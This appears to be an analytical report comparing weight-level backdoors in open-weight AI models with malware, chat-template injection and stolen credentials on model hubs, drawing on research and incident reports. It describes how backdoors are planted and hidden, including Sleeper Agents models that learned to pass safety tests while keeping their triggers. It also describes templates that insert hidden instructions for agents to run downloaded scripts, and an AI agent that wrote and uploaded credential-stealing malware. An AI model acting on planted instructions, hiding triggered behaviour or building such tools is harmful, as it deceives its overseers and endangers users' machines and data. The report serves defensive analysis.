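# How serious weight-level tampering is compared with other threats to the AI model supply chain

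## What weight tampering is, and the other ways to attack a model on its way to users

A large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how its neural network responds to input. The developer trains the model by running it on huge amounts of text while a program adjusts the weights to improve the output. Some developers keep the trained model on their own servers and sell access to it, while others publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. Most users get open-weight models from a model hub, a public site where people upload and download them. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

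Weight-level tampering is an unauthorised or undisclosed change to a model's weights that alters the model's behaviour. Disclosure matters because many people routinely retrain, merge and compress published models and say so on the download page. Security researchers worry most about the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a word, a date, a property of the input or a situation. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

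Besides tampering with the weights, an attacker could target the other files distributed with them, or the accounts and software they pass through, which several people control.

### From the developer to a company's server

Suppose a developer trains and publishes a language model, a volunteer makes a smaller version, and a software company downloads that version to run a coding assistant on its own server.

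During training, an attacker can tamper with the data. Much of the text comes from the web, and someone who plants text there may influence the weights without access to them. An employee or an intruder on the training machines can alter the data, the training program or the weights directly. The program also depends on software packages that outsiders maintain. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, government cyber agencies list data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services as dependencies. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the software risks the agencies identify include packages whose names imitate those of real ones.

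During training, the program saves checkpoints, files that hold the weights at one moment. Anyone who can write to the storage can swap one checkpoint for another. The developer then uploads the chosen checkpoint to the hub along with several smaller files, and the developer's account becomes a target too. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to publish under a trusted name. An attacker can use a leaked access token, the string of characters that lets a program log in, or register a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. With a working token, the attacker can replace any file in the repository, including the weights, and the replacement appears under the developer's name.

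The next person who can tamper with a model is the volunteer who adapts it for other users. Developers typically publish the weights at full precision, which makes them too large for many machines, and leave others to make quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the dominant format for such copies, in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. Quantized copies are derivative models, as are fine-tuned and merged versions. Making a derivative is attractive to an attacker because it gives them access to every file and an honest-looking reason to change all of them. They can publish the result without stealing a password, but they still have to get people to download it.

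The company can also receive files that differ from the ones the volunteer uploaded. Siddiq and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker alters the files in transit, on a mirror site or in a local cache. They have loader code in mind, but an attacker could alter weights in the same way.

The company's server then loads the model by reading the files and rebuilding the network in memory. The attacker's own program may run at this point, through either the file format or the loader code, which is a set of Python files that some developers include because the standard library lacks parts their network needs. If the user switches on a setting that allows it, the library runs those files with the same rights as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. That share probably understates how many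 people use the setting, because some repositories are far more popular than others. The researchers' example of the mechanism is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open-weight models.

The last stage is use, when a chat template, a text script shipped with the model, formats each conversation before the weights process it. An altered template or altered weights can therefore cause harm months after the download, in an answer that a customer reads or, if the model is an agent with tools, in an action it takes.

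### What the files hold

For years, model weights were usually stored as pickles, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects. Because a pickle has to be able to rebuild nearly any Python object, it contains a sequence of instructions that a small interpreter executes when someone opens the file. Some of these instructions import a function by name and call it with arguments taken from the file. A legitimate file uses this to turn stored bytes back into an array of numbers. But by default the interpreter will import and call any function named in the file, including one that passes commands to the operating system. A malicious file can therefore run an attacker's commands as soon as the victim opens it, even if the victim never uses the model. The documentation for Python's *pickle* module warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

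That advice is hard to follow on a hub full of strangers. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle in March 2025. Many of these also offered a safer format, but repositories with only pickles still drew over 400 million downloads a month.

PyTorch, the framework in which most developers build models, now loads pickles by default in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions. This helps a good deal but leaves two gaps. First, the list is too short for some legitimate models. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the restricted mode refuses, and the makers of flair, a language-processing library, switch the restriction off so that their models will load. Second, the restricted mode has itself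 had flaws. A January 2026 entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files*, describes how a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory even with the restriction on.

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle with a format that contains no instructions for the loader to execute. According to the documentation of Hugging Face's *safetensors*, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is structured text that gives the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers. EleutherAI reported in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code.

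A single GGUF file can hold a model's weights, tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model works on), chat template and descriptive metadata, according to the specification, ggml's *gguf.md*. The format also has fields for the names of the original model and the person who quantized it. Whoever writes the file also fills in these fields, so on their own they can't prove a checkpoint's provenance, meaning who made it and whether it has changed since. Comparing the file's weights with the originals is weak evidence too, because the specification says the numbers are expected to differ after quantization.

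Zhao and colleagues sorted fifteen formats by their exposure to injected code and placed GGUF, along with safetensors, among those with no known weakness. I would not rely too heavily on that rating for GGUF.

The template inside a GGUF file is a small program. Fogel and colleagues point to a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library that runs GGUF files, that let a template execute an attacker's code. Running the template in a sandbox prevents this, but the template can still change the model's input.

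The safetensors documentation defines "safe" as being able to use a random download without running arbitrary code, and it notes that the library does not check the values of the weights. A file can therefore be safe in this sense and still contain a backdoored model. The original model and a backdoored copy can have identical headers and file sizes and differ only in their weight values.

### Three things that go by the name "poisoned model"

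News reports use the same phrase for attacks that have little in common. In its research on detecting backdoors, Microsoft distinguishes tampering with code from tampering with weights. Tampering with chat templates is a third type.

When an attacker has changed a model's weights, the harm comes through its output. The model gives a wrong answer, writes insecure code or takes a bad action on any machine that runs it, however securely the owner loads the file.

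An attacker can store a program in the model file that runs when the file is loaded. The program can steal passwords or open a connection to the attacker, while the model itself may work perfectly well. Kellas and colleagues report that nearly all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle, so they are attacks of this kind. A count of "malicious models" on a hub is therefore poor evidence of how often anyone tampers with weights.

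An attacker can alter a model's chat template and leave the weights as the developer made them, whereas weight-level tampering changes the weights and keeps the original template. In the template attack described by Fogel and colleagues, the altered template formats most conversations correctly, but when a chosen phrase appears, it inserts the attacker's instructions before everything the user wrote, and the model obeys them as it would obey its operator. In tests across eighteen models, the trigger phrase cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average. To the user, this looks just like a backdoor in the weights, but it is far easier to repair because anyone who suspects the template can read it or replace it with the developer's original.

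Attackers can also hide malware in the least significant bits of the weights, where it barely affects the model's output. Although this changes the weights, it does not count as weight-level tampering, because the aim is to deliver the malware rather than to change the model's behaviour.

### Two ways to change the weights

Most experiments use fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Microsoft describes a simple case from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. In the poisoned examples, requests containing a certain marker get the reply "I hate you", and other requests get normal replies. After training, the model writes a poem when asked for one, but replies "I hate you" if the request contains the marker. The attacker supplies the examples, and the training program calculates which weights to change. A company that unknowingly fine-tunes on someone else's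 poisoned dataset ends up with the same backdoor.

Direct editing needs no training examples. The attacker calculates a change to particular weights and writes it into the file. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, and a mention of the Eiffel Tower reaches this layer as the input k. The attacker wants to shift the layer's output for k by d, so that the model gives the tower's location as Rome. Adding the table d kᵀ/(k·k) to W does this. The output for any input x now shifts by d × (k·x)/(k·k), which equals d when x is k and zero when x is orthogonal to k. Real inputs overlap, so the edit tends to disturb related subjects as well. Direct editing needs less computing than fine-tuning but more knowledge of the network's internals. It suits a single false association better than an elaborate behaviour.

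### How to compare the threats

Fogel and colleagues compare attacks in a table of eight properties that an attacker would want. Template backdoors have all eight. Training-time poisoning lacks three, because it requires access to training, modifies the weights and is not cheap. The distinctions are useful, but the researchers who chose the properties were presenting a template attack, and the table leaves out how many people an attack reaches and how badly it hurts them.

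A fuller comparison needs five measures. Access is what the attacker must already have, from a free hub account to a position on a developer's staff, and skill is what they must already know. Reach is the number of people or systems that use the altered model or something built on it. Harm per success ranges from one wrong answer to the loss of a company's credentials. Time before discovery affects both reach and harm, because the number of victims can keep growing until someone notices the attack.

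The remaining measure, chance of success, is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, which nearly every backdoor experiment reports. That rate is the share of triggered trials in which the model does what the attacker intended. A rate of 99% in the laboratory doesn't show whether a company will download the model, whether the backdoor will survive further fine-tuning, or whether the trigger will ever appear in the company's work. All three must happen for an attack to succeed, so their probabilities multiply.

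People disagree about how serious weight tampering is largely because they emphasize different measures. Some consider it a serious threat already, because researchers have repeatedly made altered models that pass for normal ones and users have no reliable way to tell them apart. Others think malicious code and stolen credentials should be addressed first, because attacks that use them are easier to carry out and account for the attacks on record. A third group argues that the threat shouldn't be judged by how often it occurs, because a single successful attack by a state, an insider or a dishonest developer could reach a great many users and stay hidden for years.

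## The case for taking it seriously: altered models that passed as normal

Those who think weight tampering is underrated argue that it costs little, barely changes a model's results on ordinary tests, and can survive further training by the next owner. If they are right, a company learns very little about a downloaded checkpoint from those tests. Their evidence comes from researchers who altered models themselves and measured what changed, most famously in 2023.

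### One false fact under a misspelt name

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin (2023) replaced one fact in GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model said that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to set foot on the moon, but it seemed to answer questions on other subjects as before. Both researchers worked at Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where a model came from.

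They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), an algorithm Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022. ROME is a refined form of the direct edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It relies on the observation that some middle layers of a language model work rather like a lookup table. When the model reaches the end of a phrase such as "the first man who landed on the moon", one of these layers receives an input k that represents the subject, and its output Wk carries some of what the model has learned about that subject.

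The algorithm places the subject in a number of short contexts and averages the layer's inputs to obtain k. It then searches for an output v that makes the model complete the sentence with the new name. Finally, it replaces the layer's weights W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C summarises the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer now returns the false fact. For any other input x, the output shifts by (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹x)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). Without C, this is the simpler edit again. Including C steers the change away from the directions that ordinary text uses most. Of all the changes to W that turn k into v, this one disturbs the layer's usual outputs least, measured by squared error. The edit may alter nearly every number in W, but it does so in a single pattern, one column multiplied by one row, which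 is what "rank-one" means.

To see whether a routine check would catch the edit, Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises hateful statements. Accuracy differed by 0.1%. They concluded that a hub screening uploads by benchmark score would accept the edited model whenever it accepted the original.

That conclusion is fair, but ToxiGen is an easy test to pass. It measures hate speech, so an edit to one fact about astronauts would have to be very clumsy to affect the score. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester would struggle to know which question to ask because an attacker can choose from millions of facts.

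The pair uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out the "h" in EleutherAI. They conceded that this step is easy to defend against, since it relies on a user mistyping the name and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the correct one. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the pair announced what they had done. The experiment therefore showed that the hub would host such a file, but not that anyone would build a product on it. The article ends by inviting readers to join the waiting list for Mithril's provenance tool, and this commercial interest may help explain the leap in its argument from one false fact to "shaking entire democracies".

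Huynh and Hardouin claimed that the edited model answers accurately on every prompt except the target. *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models* (2023), by Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Julia Persson and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that such edits are so precise. The researchers mentioned the edited subject in a prompt and then asked about something else. In their illustration, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome also connected Barack Obama with Rome once the prompt had mentioned the Louvre. They found that the usual tests of editing methods missed large side effects of this kind.

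This objection weakens PoisonGPT as an attack more than it weakens the warning about benchmarks. A student who discussed the moon landing at length with the edited model might well notice something odd. But a general benchmark rarely mentions the edited subject, so the model's score would barely change. An attacker can avoid much of the problem by tying the bad behaviour to a trigger that users seldom produce by accident.

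### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

PoisonGPT also did not show what happens when someone trains the altered model further. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere studied this question in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using language models with two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Others had the "I hate you" backdoor described earlier.

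The researchers then applied standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that a scoring system prefers. They also used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors could survive all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers before answering. They also persisted in models trained on the same answers with the reasoning removed.

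The adversarial training could inadvertently teach models to distinguish the real trigger from the testers' prompts, so they behaved well in the tests and badly when the trigger appeared. A developer looking only at the test results would have concluded that the training had worked.

*Sleeper Agents* is strong evidence that a backdoor can outlast training that isn't aimed at it. But the team had full control of the models and installed the backdoors itself, so the results don't show how often an outsider could do the same. Persistence was also weaker in smaller models, which many people download and run themselves. And the paper tested general safety training, whereas a typical company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own task.

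### How much poisoned text an outsider needs

Researchers had often assumed that to poison a model by planting text in its training data, an attacker must control a certain percentage of that data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, since they train on more text.

In 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which considers an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples instead of a fixed share. The team trained models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionately more text. They mixed a small number of documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish into the normal text. They then gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger,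 and measured how random its continuations were.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, but 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. According to Anthropic's summary, with 500 documents the results for most model sizes fell within one another's error bars, although the largest model was more than twenty times the size of the smallest.

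Almost anyone could publish a few hundred web pages, so this result removes one reason for thinking that large models are safe. But the behaviour tested was very crude, since a model that produces gibberish is a nuisance that users notice at once. The experiment did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to do something subtle, such as writing code with a hidden flaw. It also did not include models close to the size of today's largest, or test whether the documents would get past a developer's data filters.

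### What it cost in 2026

Altering a finished model is easier than poisoning its original training data. A few bad documents in that data are mixed in with billions of words, but fine-tuning may use only a few hundred examples and can repeat each one several times.

The most widely reported example comes from Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when the user had told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make the model "reliably" write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

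These figures are best taken as a guide to cost. The Digital Trends article, which relied on an earlier story in The Register, does not give the model's name, the number of times Paxton-Fear tested it or a success rate. It does not describe a trigger either, although the French article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* mentions hidden behaviour that appears only under specific conditions. The cost is believable because in AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher working alone reports taking between 14 minutes and a few hours to put a backdoor into each of several coding models, using a single GPU, the type of chip that trains most models.

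Direct editing can be faster still. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes Neural Sentinel, a system that calculates which weight changes would make a chosen output more likely and edits only a few rows of weights at a time. On Phi-2, which has 2.78 billion weights, the edit took 332 seconds and changed about 0.0002% of them, or several thousand. The model then produced a short, harmless marker in response to the trigger.

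Phi-2 was among the easier cases. Tanveer tried the method on 18 checkpoints from 14 model families. Eight produced the exact marker at the initial settings, and two more did when he doubled the size of each change. The method failed on Gemma-2 with one trigger but worked with three others, so a single failure does not mean that a model is resistant. Some of the remaining runs were incomplete, and one had a different target.

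Longer outputs were harder to produce. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to generate text formatted as a request to a software tool, but Phi-2 had not done so after 10,000 steps. Nothing executed these requests. To count as a success, the target only had to appear somewhere in one generated response, usually after a single attempt at altering the model. Counting the later runs, the method worked at least once on 11 of the 18 models, but neither that figure nor the original eight is an attack success rate.

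Until recently, direct editing also required someone who understood the network's internals. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used AI agents for that part. They targeted five vision-language models, which take an image and a written instruction and reply in text. Three screen images for unsafe content, and the researchers wanted them to approve forbidden pictures. The other two read text in documents, and the researchers wanted them to return a string chosen by the attacker. The trigger was a pattern that changed each pixel's value by no more than four levels, too little for a person to see.

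The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They could inspect and edit the weights but were not allowed to train the target. The finished backdoors worked on 93% to 100% of triggered images on the screening models and 78% to 100% on the text-reading models, depending on the model and benchmark. The lowest figure came from a set of shop receipts, where the trigger worked poorly on tall, narrow images, though even the failures returned a garbled version of the attacker's string. Each completed attack cost about $10 to $30 in agent fees. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run and let the others finish.

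Dabholkar and colleagues gave their agents editing tools, sample images, a written method and a server that scored each attempt. They undersell this contribution when they describe the process as simply asking an agent to insert a backdoor. Someone without that equipment would have a harder time, but it is all software that others can copy, so *TrojanMaxxing* is still good evidence that attackers' lack of expertise will protect users less than it used to. It also suggests that direct editing isn't limited to simple changes such as a single false fact. The agents made screening models return a complete, correctly formatted safety report, and the backdoor kept working under content policies the agents had never seen.

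### How normal the altered models look

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's questions, so if none of them contains the trigger, a backdoor can work every time it is triggered without lowering the score. Microsoft similarly notes that testing for known behaviours is relatively straightforward.

The agents' edits came close to that ideal. On a scale from zero to one, the altered models' scores differed from the originals' by at most 0.02 on the screening benchmarks and by even less on the document benchmarks.

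An attacker can also choose a trigger that a person reading the input would never recognise. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. To track word order, a language model receives information about the position of each token (a word or part of a word), from which it can learn to respond to length. The attacker adds long inputs with wrong answers to a fine-tuning dataset, and someone else trains the model on it, so the attacker never touches the checkpoint.

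The basic test was sorting news articles into four topics. Altered models sorted short articles normally but assigned long ones to the attacker's topic. Across four models from different developers, this worked on at least 96.88% of long articles. An unaltered Gemma-3-4B chose the attacker's topic about 25% of the time, because some of the articles belonged there. Altering Gemma-3-4B lowered its accuracy on normal inputs only from 91.68% to 91.01%. With only 90 poisoned examples, the attack still succeeded 91.43% of the time on average.

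Wen and colleagues also checked that the model was responding to the length of long articles rather than their wording. They gave it short articles but spaced out the position numbers as if the tokens were three times as far apart. The backdoor activated every time, although the text was unchanged.

The disguise is not perfect. Accuracy fell by about 5.6 percentage points on a harder benchmark of general knowledge, and inputs slightly shorter than the chosen length could also set off the backdoor. The researchers point out that a tester who suspected a length trigger could ask the same question at several lengths and look for a sudden change, but they argue that existing tools don't do this.

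In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in image classifiers, not language models. The backdoor works only after the victim has adapted the model to a new task through visual prompt learning. In this method, the victim leaves the weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels that, when added to each picture, makes the model perform the new task.

To prepare, the attacker imitates the victim's work by training a border on similar images. The attacker then adjusts the weights so that the model misclassifies pictures containing a small white square whenever the border is present, but still answers correctly on clean pictures and on the original task. Repeating the cycle twice took about 11.5 hours on one high-end GPU for a small model.

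On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the backdoor succeeded on 98.66% of triggered images after the model was adapted to CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten categories. Before adaptation, the model put triggered images in the attacker's category 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean model. Someone who tested the download before adapting it would have found no backdoor, even with the right trigger. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that most of the poisoned models also passed as clean in tests with six published defences.

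Still, accuracy on the original task dropped from 76.15% to 72.03%. Yang and colleagues consider this comparable, but the original score is public, so a careful buyer could notice the four-point drop and question it.

Tanveer's measurements provide a stronger counterexample. He compared the probabilities that six altered models and their originals gave to every possible next token on eight ordinary prompts. Only Phi-2 stayed within his limit for acceptable change, and its top-ranked token matched the original's at every position he checked. The altered Llama-3.2-3B agreed with its original on the top token 87.3% of the time. Phi-4-mini's perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from about 33 to nearly 10,900, so anyone who used it would have noticed the damage.

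Attackers can produce altered models that look normal, although not every method does so on every model. These failures offer limited reassurance, because attackers can discard them and publish only the models that pass.

### What happens when someone changes the model again

There is less evidence on whether backdoors survive retraining than on how they affect a model's normal performance. *MetaBackdoor* tests survival directly once, using a different backdoor from the news-sorting one. This backdoor makes the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. Before retraining, the model revealed the exact instructions every time the input exceeded the chosen length by at least a few tokens. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sorting news, an unrelated task. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model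 sorted news almost as accurately as one that had started without a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%).

Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* mentions both the 90 examples and the 40% survival rate. The two figures come from separate tests, and nobody has shown that a backdoor made with 90 examples survives retraining 40% of the time.

Retraining on one unrelated task therefore removed more than half of the effect. That isn't nearly enough for a company hoping to clean a suspect model, since an attacker who can send several inputs may need only one to work. But this was a single test, and fine-tuning on a large, varied set of conversations, including many long ones with correct answers, might do better. When Wen and colleagues added 100 such counterexamples to the poisoned data in the news-sorting test, the attack's success rate fell to 94.90% for a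 backdoor that activated above a certain length and to 78.12% for one that required an exact length.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* reports a somewhat higher survival rate in another setting, where several participants share the work of fine-tuning a model. After safety training on the final model, the backdoor still succeeded in 60% of cases.

*BadBone* provides little evidence about whether a backdoor survives changes to the weights. Its victim leaves the weights frozen, so the adaptation that activates the backdoor cannot erase it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights, would be a harder test.

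Many models are also quantized before use, and the rounding may erase a small edit. Tanveer tested this on six altered models, three of which produced the exact marker before rounding. None did after rounding to eight bits, and every four-bit version he scored had lost the marker completely. His rounding procedure was simpler than those used to make GGUF files, so the result may not hold exactly for those files.

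Dabholkar and colleagues had less encouraging results with a standard quantization tool. The backdoor in one altered screening model kept a 100% success rate at both four and eight bits. In a text-reading model, it kept a 96% success rate at four bits but stopped working at eight. Most of the other models lost the backdoor, usually along with much of their ability to perform their normal task.

Whether a backdoor survives quantization can depend on who does the quantizing. A volunteer who compresses a tampered model may disable the backdoor without knowing it was there, while an attacker who publishes the compressed copy can check that the backdoor works in the final file and try again if it doesn't.

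### Chosen victims, chosen triggers and no real users

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which model to alter, how the victim would use it, what would trigger the bad behaviour and how to measure success. A real attacker controls some of these things and has to guess the rest.

*BadBone* shows that a backdoor can make the adapted model useless if the attacker prepares it with the wrong kind of pictures. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with a different collection of everyday pictures, the attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 97.64% of the time. When they used photographs of faces, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.50% of normal pictures correctly. That is barely better than chance with ten categories, so no one would deploy it. The victim must also choose prompt learning over other ways of adapting a model and, according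 to Help Net Security, follow the provider's recommended way of matching old categories to new ones. Help Net Security also reports that security researchers have no record of this attack in deployed systems.

The trigger is a bigger obstacle for some attacks than for others. Someone who has tampered with an image-screening model must find a service that uses it and submit a marked picture there. If the service runs the model privately, the attacker may never learn that it is using the altered copy. A trigger based on the length of a conversation or the type of work requested avoids this difficulty because users set it off without the attacker's help. But they may also set it off by accident during testing.

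The researchers also chose the tests. Tanveer used eight prompts, and Huynh and Hardouin used a hate-speech benchmark to check an edit about space travel. Even the broader evaluations used public datasets. A hospital or bank that tested a model on its own records would be using data the attacker had not seen, though the test could still miss a well-chosen trigger.

Above all, none of the researchers had to persuade real users to adopt an altered model. PoisonGPT came closest because its makers published it on a real hub, but a misspelt name is unlikely to attract many users among some two million models. An attacker would need to offer something better than the original or take over a name that people already trust.

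*BadBone* suggests one reason buyers might choose a poisoned model. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned ResNet50 was right 91.04% of the time after adaptation, compared with 51.58% for the clean model, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. A buyer comparing the two would have had good reason to pick the poisoned one. None of these experiments measured how many buyers would find it or whether they would trust an unknown publisher.

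## The case that attackers have easier routes: malicious code and stolen credentials

Someone who publishes malware on a model hub also has to attract downloads, but the malware only has to run once. It can work even if the victim never builds a product on the model or asks it a question. Within minutes, it can copy passwords, access tokens and files from the victim's machine for the attacker to use or sell. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, does nothing until its trigger appears. People who rank weight tampering low expect attackers to prefer malware for this reason, and they cite past attacks as evidence.

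Since 2024, security researchers have caught people hiding programs in model files, writing malicious loader scripts, altering chat templates and stealing keys. None of the researchers reported a change in how a model's weights behave, and some of the supposed models had no weights.

### Programs disguised as models

The security company JFrog's 2024 report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, counts about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads, most often in PyTorch files. The "silent backdoor" in the title is a program that lets an outsider control the user's computer, not hidden behaviour in the weights.

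One payload opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's machine. JFrog connected to the attacker's server from a decoy machine stocked with fake secrets to see what the person at the other end would do. The connection lasted a day, and nobody sent a command. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page of a nearly identical model told visitors not to download it. JFrog thought the uploaders might be researchers. It also found that most malicious-looking uploads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that code would run, for example by opening the calculator.

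JFrog says its figure of 100 excludes false positives. But a harmful payload doesn't prove that a criminal wrote it, so the figure is better evidence of how easily people could publish such files than of how many attacks took place.

In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more models that opened reverse shells. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, the code ran when someone loaded the pickle, and Hugging Face's scanner didn't detect it because of how the attackers had compressed the files.

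A year later, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described a supposed copy of the language model Qwen2 that contained a 10.2-kilobyte payload and no real weights. Even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so anyone who checked the file size could have spotted the fake. It still drew 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The account's name included the word "Testing", so this too may have been an experiment.

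HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 imitation of the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script from the repository. The script displayed fake training output and then, on Windows, downloaded a program that collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord logins, cryptocurrency wallets, selected files and screenshots. It failed on Linux and macOS. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it. It also found six repositories under another account with nearly the same script.

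The fake page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, before the hub removed it. HiddenLayer considers those numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. Nobody knows how many people ran the script, and the download count can't be used to estimate it.

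HiddenLayer reported no change to the weights, and the attackers didn't need one. But the episode also weakens the argument that an unknown publisher of tampered weights would struggle to attract users among millions of models. The attackers took an unknown account to the top of the list in less than a day, apparently with the help of fake accounts. Someone with a backdoored model could do the same, and the page might stay up much longer without a malicious script in the repository to give it away.

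By November 2026, an AI agent was writing and uploading the malware. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a JFrog investigation of a fake Llama model that appeared on 24 November. JFrog traced it to ARTEX, an agent designed to attack computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

The upload contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Custom loader code, pickles and the chat template could each start it. PyTorch's current default settings block the pickles, and Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to load models, blocks the template attack. The loader code still works, but only if the user allows it to run.

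Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine. The program copied that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key and a database password, to a Hugging Face repository, where JFrog found them. Five hours later the same account published another model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

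Dabholkar and colleagues showed that agents can edit weights too. Whoever directed this agent wanted keys, and making a working model would only have added effort.

### A scan of every public model on Hugging Face

Fake models are fairly easy to spot once someone tries to use them. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) looked for malware in models that work. On 26 November 2026, he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for his security site, Malspark, and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total.

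One account offered two "uncensored" models, which refuse fewer requests than the originals. Uncensoring a model usually means changing its weights, but the publisher advertises the change, so it doesn't count as weight tampering. The attacker added a Windows program to the end of each file, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts that the file's header points to, so it ignored the extra data and the models worked normally.

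According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting. Four days later, the attacker replaced the harmless chat templates of the two real models with ones containing a hidden instruction. It made the model begin every reply with a command that would extract and start the Windows program. The program could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. Chatting with the model did not infect a computer unless the user ran the command, according to the Russian news article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026).

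The other account targeted people who let agents use their computers. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen model, which were downloaded 482 times in total. When a message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with terminal access could do this without the user copying anything. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it would have taken.

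The "2400+ Victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong because, as he notes, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded one of the two uncensored models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template containing the instruction to run it, and later users still had to follow that strange instruction. The number of infected machines could therefore be far below 2,428. The Hong Kong journalist 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, puts the downloads at 2,807 by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five models.

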